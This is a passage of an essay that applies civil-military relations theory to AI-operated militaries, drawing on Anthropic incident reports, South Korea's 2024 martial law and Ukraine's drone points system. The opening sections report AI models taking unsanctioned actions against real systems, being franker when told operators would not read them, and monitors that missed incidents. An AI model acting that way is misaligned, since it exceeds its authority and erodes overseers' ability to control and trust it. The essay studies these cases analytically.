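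Anthropic qualified its criticism by noting that in all four incidents the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. It found no sign of other goals, coordination between agents or attempts to hide what they had done. A separate case shows that such incidents can also happen without a misconfigured test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

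In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

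### Was it shirking?

The models arguably shirked in Feaver's sense. His test is whether the agent does what the principal wants, and Anthropic did not want its models to break into strangers' computers. Their effort does not excuse them, just as MacArthur's did not excuse him. The civil-military problem has always included soldiers who do more than civilians authorized, as well as those who do less.

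A shirking officer wants something different from what the civilians want, and weighs the benefit of acting on that preference against the risk of getting caught. By Anthropic's account, the models were trying to do the assigned task and had no aims of their own, and they worked on systems that recorded every step. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic told it that its operators would not read them, and in 13 percent otherwise. Agents that are franker in private are a familiar problem for principals, though Anthropic does not consider the effect large and did not find that the model was knowingly dishonest.

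Calling a bad result shirking explains nothing if every bad result counts as shirking. This is the problem with defending the theory by saying that the models preferred finishing the task to avoiding harm, and that this preference was the gap between agent and principal. One could describe any mistake this way, even saying that a clumsy soldier prefers to be clumsy.

The principal was also partly at fault, because none of the instructions said which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. With Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more steps since then. An army could not rely on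 models that lose track of the rules of engagement that quickly, even if they intend to follow them.

*Principled Agents* offers a better comparison than shirking because it describes agents that fill gaps in their orders from habit. A military service gets its habits from its culture, and an AI model gets them from training. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training is simulated. Armed forces would presumably also train AI on simulated wars, since there are too few real ones, and a model with the same habit might treat a real city as part of an exercise.

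Reckless pursuit of an assigned task therefore needs its own category. The distinction matters because pressure against shirking can make recklessness worse. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic used some early training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked its task. Anthropic worried that the exercises were making the model lazy, so it trained one version with them and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. A version it later trained on more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

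A defense ministry could easily make the same choice. Many commanders would prefer a system that continues its mission without asking over one that stops to ask whether it may cross a border, and they might change their minds only after the first system crossed a border it shouldn't have.

### What improves for civilians

Monitoring AI has advantages that no defense minister has had with human officers, the first being a more complete record of the work. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the four incidents. No general staff leaves such a complete record, and a team of human inspectors could not read one that long. Feaver's theory implies that civilians will monitor more closely as monitoring takes fewer resources, and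 AI could greatly reduce the resources needed.

A record is useful only if someone finds the important part in time. The January incident came to light in August, after Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 runs had missed it. A seven-month delay would be far too long in a war. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the first three incidents. The newest monitors, which can halt a model while it is acting, caught the behavior reliably, but one that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

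Investigators can also rerun an AI's decision with one fact changed, which Truman could not do with MacArthur. The research model looked responsible when it stopped its attack, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. An inquiry into a human officer would have had only the one good decision to go on, and might have found the officer trustworthy.

A weakness of reruns, as of field exercises, is that the subject may know the situation is not real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. An army would want to know what a model does when it is convinced that the people it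 faces are real, which is very difficult to test safely.

Because copies are identical, investigators who learn how one unit responds to an ambiguous order also learn something about the others, whereas they learn little about one human battalion by inspecting another. They can also ask a fresh copy to judge the evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, though it would share any flaw that does not depend on the first copy's situation.

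Civilians would still depend on whoever holds the logs. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it redacted nothing. METR has since had much wider access to investigate the four incidents. Legislators have had less information. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's letter to Congress called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this description, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

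Feaver's theory applies to a company's executives and engineers with little adjustment, because they have careers to lose and p is well above zero. A government could make it an offense to misreport what a military model has done. It would also need its own copy of the logs and people outside the company who could read them. Otherwise, q would be too low for the penalty to matter.

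## Control through ties to society, tested on South Korea's martial law

Officers may also accept civilian control because they feel part of the society that elects the government. Morris Janowitz, an American sociologist, developed this explanation in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). A model has no hometown and no neighbors, so the explanation does not seem to apply to an AI-operated force. The more such ties restrain human soldiers, the more control civilians would lose by replacing them with AI. South Korea provided a test in December 2024, when its president sent troops to stop parliament from voting.

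### Janowitz's constabulary force

Janowitz divided American officers into two schools. Absolutists saw war as the basis of international relations and total victory as its purpose. Pragmatists saw force as one tool alongside economics and ideology. He leaned toward the pragmatists and thought the armed forces should become a "constabulary force", something like a police force for international affairs. In the definition quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, such a force is always prepared to act, keeps to the minimum use of force and "seeks viable international relations, rather than victory". Janowitz later admitted that the book had only "vaguely expressed" the idea.

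Huntington wanted officers to live by their own standards, apart from politics. Janowitz thought a constabulary force could not work that way, because officers who have to decide how little force is enough are constantly making political judgments. Such officers need to understand politics and share the values of civilian society, and Janowitz expected those values to restrain them along with laws and oversight. If a president ordered the army to close parliament, Huntington's ideal officer would object because soldiers should stay out of politics, while Janowitz's would object as a citizen who wants a parliament.

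In 1996 Feaver criticized both theories for relying on officers' professionalism. Janowitz's theory has a further difficulty because an officer may have ties to only one part of a divided society. President Yoon Suk Yeol filled key posts in South Korea's security services with graduates of his old high school, according to an analysis by the German research institute GIGA (2025), and these social ties helped him.

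### The night of December 3

Yoon, a conservative, had spent his presidency fighting a National Assembly controlled by the opposition. At about 10:30 p.m. he declared martial law, and the army chief issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. To force him to end it, lawmakers had to reach the chamber and vote before the troops could stop them.

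About 1,500 troops took part, with 12 helicopters and some 10,000 live rounds, according to defense ministry figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* (2024). The Constitutional Court later established the main orders, and The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* sets them out:

- Yoon told the Special Warfare Command to "break down the door and pull out those inside", because too few lawmakers had arrived for a vote.
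- The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told the Defense Counterintelligence Command to locate the Assembly's speaker and party leaders for possible arrest.
- Other troops went to the National Election Commission to inspect its computers, because Yoon suspected election fraud.

The first delay came when a colonel at the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let the helicopters into Seoul's airspace because their mission was unclear. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) names him as Kim Moon-sang. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) puts the delay at more than 40 minutes, but in a timed account by Kyunghyang Shinmun, the helicopters waited near the city for only 12 minutes.

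A commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade held on to the live ammunition and told the troops to avoid contact with civilians. Special forces broke windows to get into the main building but hesitated to use more force. An opposition aide quoted in The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* thought soldiers were deliberately ignoring lawmakers who climbed over the walls. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of the counterintelligence troops bound for the election commission stopped at a convenience store to eat instant noodles. Other troops entered the commission, took staff members' phones and photographed the computer system.

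At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The troops soon withdrew, and Yoon complied with the vote before dawn.

### How the courts judged the soldiers

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. It found that the Assembly could vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, but that this did not make Yoon's conduct less serious. "Passive" is accurate because most of the soldiers went where Yoon sent them and then did less than he wanted.

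Criminal courts have severely punished officers who held back only after their operations had begun. Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command, said three days later that he had disobeyed the order to drag out lawmakers. But The Korea Times (2024) reports that he had also relayed the defense minister's demands to field commanders. On September 21, 2026, a Seoul court found that Kwak had played the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to block the vote. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi, 2026) reports that the court sentenced him to nine years, after reducing the term because he had confessed early and testified consistently.

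The same court gave four other commanders 10 to 18 years. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, got 15. The court counted in his favor that he had told his troops to go unarmed, but it attributed the lack of violence to passive field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance. In August a different panel of the court's judges had sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, whose special forces broke the windows, to 12 years and the head of the 1st Airborne Brigade to 10, according to Financial News (2026).

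Colonel Cho Seong-hyun had testified at Yoon's impeachment trial that Lee Jin-woo ordered him to enter the building and pull out lawmakers. In August 2026 prosecutors indicted Cho too. They said his conduct could not count as a refusal of orders, The Asia Business Daily reported. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reported that they had evidence he told waiting units to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons.

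Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, and both sides appealed. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the trial court gave him some credit for the restrained use of force. On December 4, an appellate court also sentenced him to 23 years on charges that he sent drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

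### Why the soldiers held back

Conscripts played almost no part in the troops' refusal to attack South Korea's parliament, even though the country drafts its young men. Yoon falsely claimed that he had sent no conscripts. The Capital Defense Command deployed 61 enlisted soldiers, about 4 percent of the whole force, and none of its troops entered the main building, according to The Asia Business Daily's *61 Soldiers Deployed to National Assembly During Martial Law*. Most of the troops came from the special forces, whose officers and sergeants are career soldiers.

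This rules out the simplest version of the social explanation but not Janowitz's, which concerned professionals. The Korea Daily article credits a generation of soldiers who will not follow orders that make no sense to them. In *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, Wang (2025) thinks that younger officers, and those who did not attend the military academy, were more likely to put the public above one leader. Small Wars Journal describes a former member of the special forces unit deployed at the Assembly who went there and urged the troops to show restraint. The 1st Airborne Brigade, which had played a pivotal part in the military's seizure of power in 1979 and 1980, had the same job in 2024, but its soldiers had grown up in a democracy.

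South Korean commanders also knew that generals can go to prison. Amnesty International traces the soldiers' restraint to the trials over Gwangju, the city where the army killed pro-democracy protesters in 1980. Kwak gave a similar reason for disobeying. He said in BNN Bloomberg's *Special forces chief in Seoul defied order to drag out lawmakers* (2024) that troops who dragged lawmakers out "would naturally be held legally responsible later". His explanation is direct evidence for Feaver's theory, although by then he had strong reason to say he had refused.

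Professional ethics was a weak safeguard that night. Much of the force complied, which GIGA sees as a "worrisome failure" to absorb the duty to refuse unlawful orders. Yoon's planning was also poor. Field commanders received broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly", with no rules of engagement. GIGA thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

Social ties probably explain the soldiers' conduct at the Assembly better than they explain the helicopters' delay. Soldiers at the windows could see the people they would have to hurt. The colonel who held up the helicopters was nowhere near the crowd and wanted to know the purpose of the flight. Fear of prosecution could have influenced both the soldiers and the colonel. No one has determined how much each motive mattered, and they may have worked only in combination.

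### The same night with AI units

Yoon's circle had to keep its plans secret, which limited how many staff officers could work on them. With a capable AI system, a handful of conspirators could have overcome this obstacle and written detailed orders for every unit, without replacing any soldiers. If AI had also run the units, another safeguard would have had to take the place of each human hesitation.

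| Moment | What people did | What designers would have to build in |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters approach Seoul | A colonel asks what the mission is and refuses entry | Air control withholds clearance until someone states a lawful purpose, even in an emergency |
| Troops prepare to deploy | Commanders keep live rounds out of soldiers' hands | Units cannot arm themselves among their own civilians without approval from outside the chain of command |
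| Lawmakers climb the walls | Soldiers look away | Units recognize lawmakers and let them pass, whatever the decree says |
| Yoon orders lawmakers out | Generals pass on the order, and field units stall | Every agent checks the order, refuses it and reports it |
| Troops head for the election commission | Military lawyers object, and some troops waste time | Units leave the computers alone unless a court confirms a warrant |
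| The Assembly votes | Troops withdraw | The Assembly can reach the units directly, and the president cannot block the message |

Law-following AI would handle the case in the fourth row, because an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament is plainly illegal. A request to fly special forces into the capital is not plainly illegal. If North Korea attacked, those forces might be needed there, and a 12-minute delay could lead to deaths. Designers could limit the delay to flights headed for parliament, the courts or the election commission, but a president could name a park next to one of those buildings as the destination.

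AI units would also be easier to deceive. NK News' *ROK army allegedly put on alert for North Korea threat* quotes an opposition lawmaker as saying that the army put special forces on alert for a "serious" situation involving North Korea hours before the declaration. Soldiers who landed at the Assembly found lawmakers and angry citizens instead. An AI unit's cameras would show the same people, but its operators could tell it that these people were infiltrators or that the operation was an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems under a similar misconception.

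Still, human soldiers set a low standard. Hundreds of them boarded helicopters and buses that night to shut down a parliament. An AI force that reliably recognized the purpose of the operation would not have left its bases. But an AI force that failed to recognize the purpose, or that someone had trained to obey Yoon, would not have delayed by stopping for noodles, as some of the soldiers did.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

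Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, described this danger in 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Roff noted that even the harshest dictators have needed people to carry out repression. They must pay those people or give them status, and worry that they will change sides. Roff argued that a ruler with autonomous weapons linked to surveillance could do without many of them, and could frighten other supporters into obeying instead of rewarding them.

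Roff considers the objection that no leader can rule without a large bureaucracy, whose members also want something in return. This has been true so far, but Roff replies that no regime has yet had AI-operated weapons. People would still have to maintain the machines, and they could refuse too, though a reader commenting on the post points out that there would be fewer of them. Remote operators of riot-control robots could sit unarmed in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists could watch them and digital records would show who had hesitated.

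The argument concerned authoritarian regimes, but Yoon was an elected president. IGCC's *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration* stresses that the defining feature of the crisis was a civilian's misuse of the military. Soldiers' reluctance checked that misuse and protected the Assembly in 2024, but it could also frustrate a government carrying out a lawful policy that soldiers dislike. Rules that protect only parliament and other specified institutions would interfere less with ordinary civilian control than a general reluctance to carry out orders.

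### Casualties and support for war

Society also has influence over the armed forces because soldiers have families, who suffer when a government sends those soldiers to fight. John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. On this pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. A force that put no soldiers at risk would spare a government even the early casualties, each of which reduces support more than a later one does.

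Mueller's figures come from two long wars in which casualties rose as time passed and much else went wrong. Experiments can better separate the effect of casualties from these other factors. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, reports experiments in which Americans read about hypothetical military operations and supported those with drones more than those with ground troops. But people may also imagine a shorter and smaller war when they read about drones, so the difference may not come from casualties alone.

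In *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that Americans don't simply recoil from losses and will tolerate casualties if they expect to win. If so, removing the casualties would add little support for a war that voters expect to succeed, and more for one they think is failing. That is worrying because governments are often slow to abandon failing wars. Voters would still have reasons to object, including the expense, the civilians killed and the risk of retaliation at home, but families would no longer be losing relatives in the military.

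### Minimum force for machines

Robots may be better suited than people to one part of the constabulary role Janowitz described, because they cannot die. A frightened soldier in a crowd may shoot in self-defense. If a crowd pushes over a robot, the only loss is money, so its designers could forbid it to use force to protect itself. They would need an exception or a safeguard for its weapons, since a crowd could otherwise take a machine gun from a robot that never resisted.

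Specifying minimum force is harder because the phrase has two possible meanings. A designer could instruct the machine to achieve its aim with as little force as possible, or to stay under a fixed limit even if that means failing. At the Assembly, machines following the first instruction would have carried the lawmakers out gently, while machines following the second, with a ban on touching anyone, would have failed to stop the vote.

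The first instruction could even make repression easier. The comment under Roff's post notes that robots could suppress protests with less lethal force and so avoid creating powerful symbols for the opposition. Janowitz's definition fits the second instruction better, because it puts workable relations above victory. It also goes against military habit, since *Peacekeeping and the Just War Tradition* says soldiers usually think about how much force they can use rather than how much they should.

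A fixed ban on all contact with civilians is easy to state, but it would prevent a machine from pulling a hostage out of a building. Setting different limits for different missions would solve that problem, and would let whoever assigns the mission choose the limit. The machine would also have to accept failure when it reached the limit, and a developer may be tempted to skimp on training for that, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

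## Control through agreement with citizens, tested on Ukraine's drone forces

Janowitz expected soldiers to restrain themselves because they share society's values. Rebecca Schiff instead emphasized agreement between the military, the political elite and the citizens. In a 1995 article, *Civil-Military Relations Reconsidered*, Schiff argued that a military is less likely to intervene in domestic politics when these three partners agree on what kind of military the country should have. Schiff called this agreement concordance.

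Ukraine is a useful test because its citizens helped create the drone force that now does much of the army's fighting. They paid for drones, designed them and flew them.

### Three partners and four indicators

Most theories of civil-military relations have two sides, soldiers and politicians. Schiff counts citizens separately, since an army can be on good terms with a cabinet while much of the country hates it. The three partners have to agree on four things:

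- **Social composition of the officer corps.** Officers may come from some groups more than others, as long as the partners accept it. In India, Sikhs are about 2.5 percent of the population but at least 10 percent of officers.
- **Political decision-making.** Some process has to settle the military's budget, size and equipment, whether in an open parliament or a closed cabinet.
- **Recruitment method.** The state can coerce people into serving or persuade them. Even a draft counts as persuasion if citizens accept the need for it.
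- **Military style.** This covers how the armed forces look, the ethos that drives them and what people think of them.

Concordance requires neither a democracy nor the separation of soldiers from politics that Huntington wanted, so it is not the same as civilian control. If the three partners agreed to give the army a large say in government, Schiff's theory would still predict no coup.

### India, Pakistan and the direction of cause

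Schiff's 2009 book, *The Military and Domestic Politics*, applies the theory to several countries, including Israel and Argentina. The neatest comparison is between India and Pakistan, which Schiff covers in a chapter called *From military professionalism to coup d'etat* (2009). The two countries divided the British Indian Army in 1947, so their officers started with much the same training and traditions. India has never had a coup, but Pakistan's army took power in 1958 and has done so several times since.

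Schiff attributes the difference to concordance, which India had and Pakistan lacked in its early years. Bengalis were more than half of Pakistan's population but held few officer posts, and Schiff argues that their alienation helped prevent agreement among the three partners.

Schiff had accused Huntington of imposing an American model on other countries. Zulfiqar Ali's *Contradiction of Concordance Theory* (2014) made the same accusation against Schiff. A later reply in the dispute, *Pakistan, Military Coup, and Concordance*, argued that concordance theory fails to explain Pakistan's coups and unintentionally imposes a Western style of governance.

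The main difficulty is that agreement may be a result of good civil-military relations rather than their cause. Suppose India's army stayed out of politics because the ruling Congress party was too strong to challenge. Indians would then never have lived under military rule, and would have had little reason to mind how many officers were Sikhs. Schiff would find agreement, but it would not have been what prevented a coup. Disagreement is also easy to find after a coup, when people are looking for it.

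The theory also doesn't specify how much disagreement is dangerous. Schiff cited Israel's exemption of ultra-Orthodox Jews from military service as an arrangement the partners accepted. That agreement has since collapsed, and in 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the state had to draft ultra-Orthodox men. The dispute has been bitter but has not led to a coup.

Two partners can also side against the third. María José Moyano's *Argentina's Lost Patrol* (1995) cites a survey from the week after Argentina's 1966 coup, in which 66 percent of respondents were satisfied with the change of government. In another survey, more than 77 percent thought the coup had been necessary. Within two years, 70 percent considered the military regime no better than the government it had overthrown.

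### From donated drones to a points system

Ukrainians began buying drones for their army long before the state bought them in large numbers. In June 2022 a foundation run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula raised roughly $20 million in three days for Turkish Bayraktar drones. The manufacturer then gave Ukraine three drones for free, and the foundation spent the money on satellite imagery instead. A month later the government started the Army of Drones, a campaign that asked people to donate money and their own hobby drones. In 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military, though ordinary brigades have drone units too.

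The Army of Drones Bonus, a program that rewards units for successful strikes, now carries the campaign's name. It works through Brave1, a government-backed program that connects soldiers with manufacturers:

1. A unit uploads video of a strike to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software.
2. Specialists at Brave1 check the video.
3. The unit receives points for a verified hit, and the number depends on the target.
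4. The unit spends its points on Brave1 Market, an online store for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment.

The defense ministry changes the points it awards as the war changes. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) lists the main adjustments. The ministry doubled the points for hitting Russian personnel in September 2025, when Russia was sending small groups of infantry to attack. In March 2026 it added a bonus for new ways of using uncrewed systems, and in April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. On December 4 it announced that short-range air defense units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down a jet-powered drone. The ministry also publishes rankings of the units.

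Units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year, according to the ministry. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that more than 774,000 items had been delivered by November. A separate ordering system, DOT-Chain Defence, delivers one in five of the drones that Ukraine's procurement agency buys, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*. The rest reach the troops in other ways, so central supply remains important.

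Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or roughly 8,300 a day in October. The ministry puts the year's total at more than 2 million and says the strikes killed or seriously injured over 320,000 Russian soldiers. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate, and its own program checks the claims, but the videos make them more credible than most wartime figures. A hit does not always destroy the target.

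### How much of this is autonomous

People still appear to fly most of these drones. In June, Korshak (2026) wrote in *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* that probably no army had ever faced as many skilled drone pilots as Russia was facing in southern Ukraine. The extra points for killing Russian operators suggest that Russia's drones also depend heavily on people.

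Software does some of the work of finding and hitting targets. Ukraine's Avengers system analyzes more than 100,000 battlefield video streams a month to detect targets. After a pilot has chosen a target, a guidance kit can steer the drone over the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would provide Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits. Even if every drone hit its target, those kits would last about four days at October's rate of hits, though Ukraine has other suppliers.

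Adam Ropelewski wrote in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that he had seen no evidence of any nation using an AI-enabled weapon without a human in the loop. This may be too strong, because a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. A human in the loop may also only pick a target before the software takes over, and Ukraine's monthly totals do not show how often that happens.

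Ukraine's large force of machines is therefore mostly piloted remotely and still far from AI-operated. Its drones have moved many soldiers away from the most dangerous positions, but those soldiers are still in the military.

### Training data and developers in place of officers

Ukraine's drone forces have recruited many of their members from civilian life. Robert Brovdi, who took command of the Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2025, was a grain trader before the invasion.

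If AI filled the officer posts, the model's training data could be one substitute for the social composition of the officer corps. Avengers Labs, an AI-training platform from the team behind DELTA, has about five million labeled battlefield images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Such images affect what a system recognizes and what mistakes it makes. A system trained on too few images of farmers might mistake a farmer for a soldier. Better data could fix that error, but it would not give farmers a representative in the officer corps.

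The data can also come from another society. Britain has arranged access to Avengers Labs for 12 of its defense companies, and Denmark's military AI center gained access in November. A Danish targeting system could therefore be trained on data from a war that Denmark's army did not fight in.

Developers are a better substitute for officers, because they make decisions and a parliament can question them. By Schiff's standard, they would not have to resemble the population, any more than India's officers do, but citizens would have to know who they were and accept them in that role. Officers also connect the army to civilians, because they hear complaints from relatives and neighbors. A few engineers in one city would be a much weaker connection.

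### Who decides what the force needs

The points system divides decisions about equipment between the ministry and the units. The ministry can award more points for a target, and commanders choose the equipment that suits their crews. Since August, commanders have also been able to order drones built to their own specifications, according to TechRadar's *Brave1 is letting Ukrainian troops custom-order armed ground robots*. If a drone keeps failing, soldiers can stop buying it.

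Ukrainian citizens have less influence over these decisions, but they can still pressure the government. In July 2025, while martial law barred elections, parliament curbed the independence of two anti-corruption agencies. Street protests made parliament reverse the decision within ten days.

Points would not motivate an AI unit, but developers could use the same table in training as the score that a model learns to maximize. The ministry could then redirect the whole force by changing a number and retraining the model. Human crews already have an incentive to neglect work that earns nothing, such as waiting to confirm that a figure in a field is a soldier. A model trained on the table might neglect such work more consistently, because there would be no tired or uneasy pilot to make an exception. Publishing the table would at least let citizens see what the government was rewarding.

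### Buying machines instead of recruiting soldiers

Agreement in Ukraine is probably weakest on recruitment. The government lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25 in 2024. Many men hide from recruiters, and tens of thousands of soldiers have left their units without permission. Ukrainians can support the war and still refuse to fight in it, which is one reason drones are attractive to the government.

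Schiff's indicator already includes procurement, because a state that raises an army takes taxes for supplies as well as recruits. As machines replace soldiers, the army needs fewer recruits and more money, which governments can usually get with less consent. People who avoid the draft deprive the army of soldiers, but taxpayers who dislike the army generally still pay, because employers and shops collect much of the tax.

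Some of the money comes from abroad. In November Britain promised more than 1,000 long-range drones as part of a £260 million aid package. Ukrainians welcome this help, but another government with rich allies or oil to sell could equip an AI-operated force that most of its citizens opposed.

### The style of a drone force

Ukraine's drone forces are recognizable by their strike videos, call signs, "ace" pilots and public rankings. Laichter describes the points and rankings as gamification. Keeping score of deaths lets the public follow particular units, much as they might follow a sports team, though some people may find it distasteful.

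The units also have relatives and donors, and people kneel by the road when a soldier's funeral passes. A ministry could give AI units names, badges and a place in a parade, but the public might still take less notice of a force with no dead to mourn. Style would then measure how well the ministry publicized its AI units rather than the agreement Schiff had in mind.

### Who can withdraw consent

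Citizens' agreement can restrain a military only if citizens can withhold something it needs. In Ukraine, donors can stop giving, engineers can quit, and crews can refuse to fly. An AI-operated force might need only its budget and a few engineers. Most of those engineers might work for companies, which are not among Schiff's three partners.

It is also unclear whether the military would still be a partner. Schiff expects trouble when officers disagree with the other partners about matters such as the budget, and a model need not have any comparable grievance. If it did what the government wanted, the political elite and the military would always agree. A coup would become less likely, but citizens would have no part in preventing it. Politicians could then have the army's support against the public, whereas the army that opposed Argentina's politicians in 1966 had public support. Schiff's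 theory concerns when soldiers intervene in politics, so it would not predict what happened next.

Desch's theory could also explain Ukraine's experience, since it implies that the Russian threat alone could keep civilian control firm. Schiff replied to this kind of argument with the case of Israel, where she claimed that concordance, not the threat, had kept the army out of politics. Ukraine's experience cannot show which explanation is right, because the threat and public support for the army have both been present since 2022.

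Ukraine shows that a military can give machines a large part of the fighting without losing public consent. But Ukraine still needs citizens to fly the drones and hold the ground, so its experience cannot show whether consent would restrain a force that did not need citizens. A better test would come after the war if Ukraine kept its drones, automated most of the crews' work, and then used the force in a way the public opposed.

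To preserve its citizens' influence, a government could reserve some essential job for them, such as arming the drones, and have them serve short terms. If enough of them refused, the force would stop. An enemy could also stop the force by attacking them, so a country fighting for survival would have a strong reason to automate their job too.

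## Motive and opportunity for a coup when the soldiers are AI

Schiff's theory predicts when an army will stay out of politics. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist Samuel Finer found it surprising that armies ever stay out, since soldiers have weapons, a chain of command and often more prestige than politicians. He argued that an army intervenes when it has both a disposition and an opportunity to do so.

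Replacing officers with AI would remove most of the reasons armies have had for rebelling. It would also remove the comrades a plotter has to win over and leave the government with no other force to turn to.

### Disposition and opportunity

Finer divided the military's disposition to intervene in politics into motive and mood. Some officers are motivated by a belief that they have a duty to save the nation. Others act for their class or region, for the army's budget and independence, or for their own careers. Mood is the feeling that leads officers to act on a long-standing motive, typically confidence in the army's strength combined with anger at some humiliation.

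Unlike Huntington, Finer thought professionalism could make officers more likely to intervene. Officers who see themselves as servants of the state may decide to rescue it from the government of the day, and they may resent politicians who order them to police their own citizens. He therefore thought professional pride was not enough unless officers also believed in civilian supremacy.

Opportunity comes largely from civilians' dependence on the army. Finer argued that war usually increases this dependence. During the Second World War, American civilians left most big strategic decisions to the Chiefs of Staff and gave them a say in running the economy. A government also depends more on its army when it uses it as a police force. A popular army can intervene more easily.

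Whether the public agrees on who has the right to rule also matters. In the Kapp Putsch of 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin without much trouble, but they could not govern because workers went on strike and officials refused to cooperate. The coup collapsed within days.

Finer described four levels of intervention:

- **Influence.** The military persuades civilians, as any other part of the government may.
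- **Blackmail.** It threatens to attack the government, or to stop defending it, unless civilians meet its demands.
- **Displacement.** It replaces one civilian government with another.
- **Supplantment.** It removes civilian rule and governs itself.

### Joining the side that will win

A general with a motive and an opportunity still needs other officers to go along. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied how those officers decide, using 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He compared a coup to a coordination game, in which each player mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. He rejected the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

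*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. This would explain why coups are rarely bloody, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes, since officers will not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. It would also explain why plotters rush to the radio station, because they have to convince everyone else that they have already won.

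Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an officer gains 2 units from joining a coup that succeeds and loses 10 from joining one that fails. Staying loyal costs the officer 3 units if the coup succeeds and earns 1 if it fails. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, joining is the better choice when

2p − 10(1 − p) ≥ −3p + (1 − p)

This gives p ≥ 11/16, or about 69 percent. An officer who thinks the coup has a 50 percent chance of success stays loyal. A broadcast that raises the estimate to 70 percent persuades the same officer to join, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Each officer who joins makes success more likely.

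Singh's best example is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off the attack on parliament.

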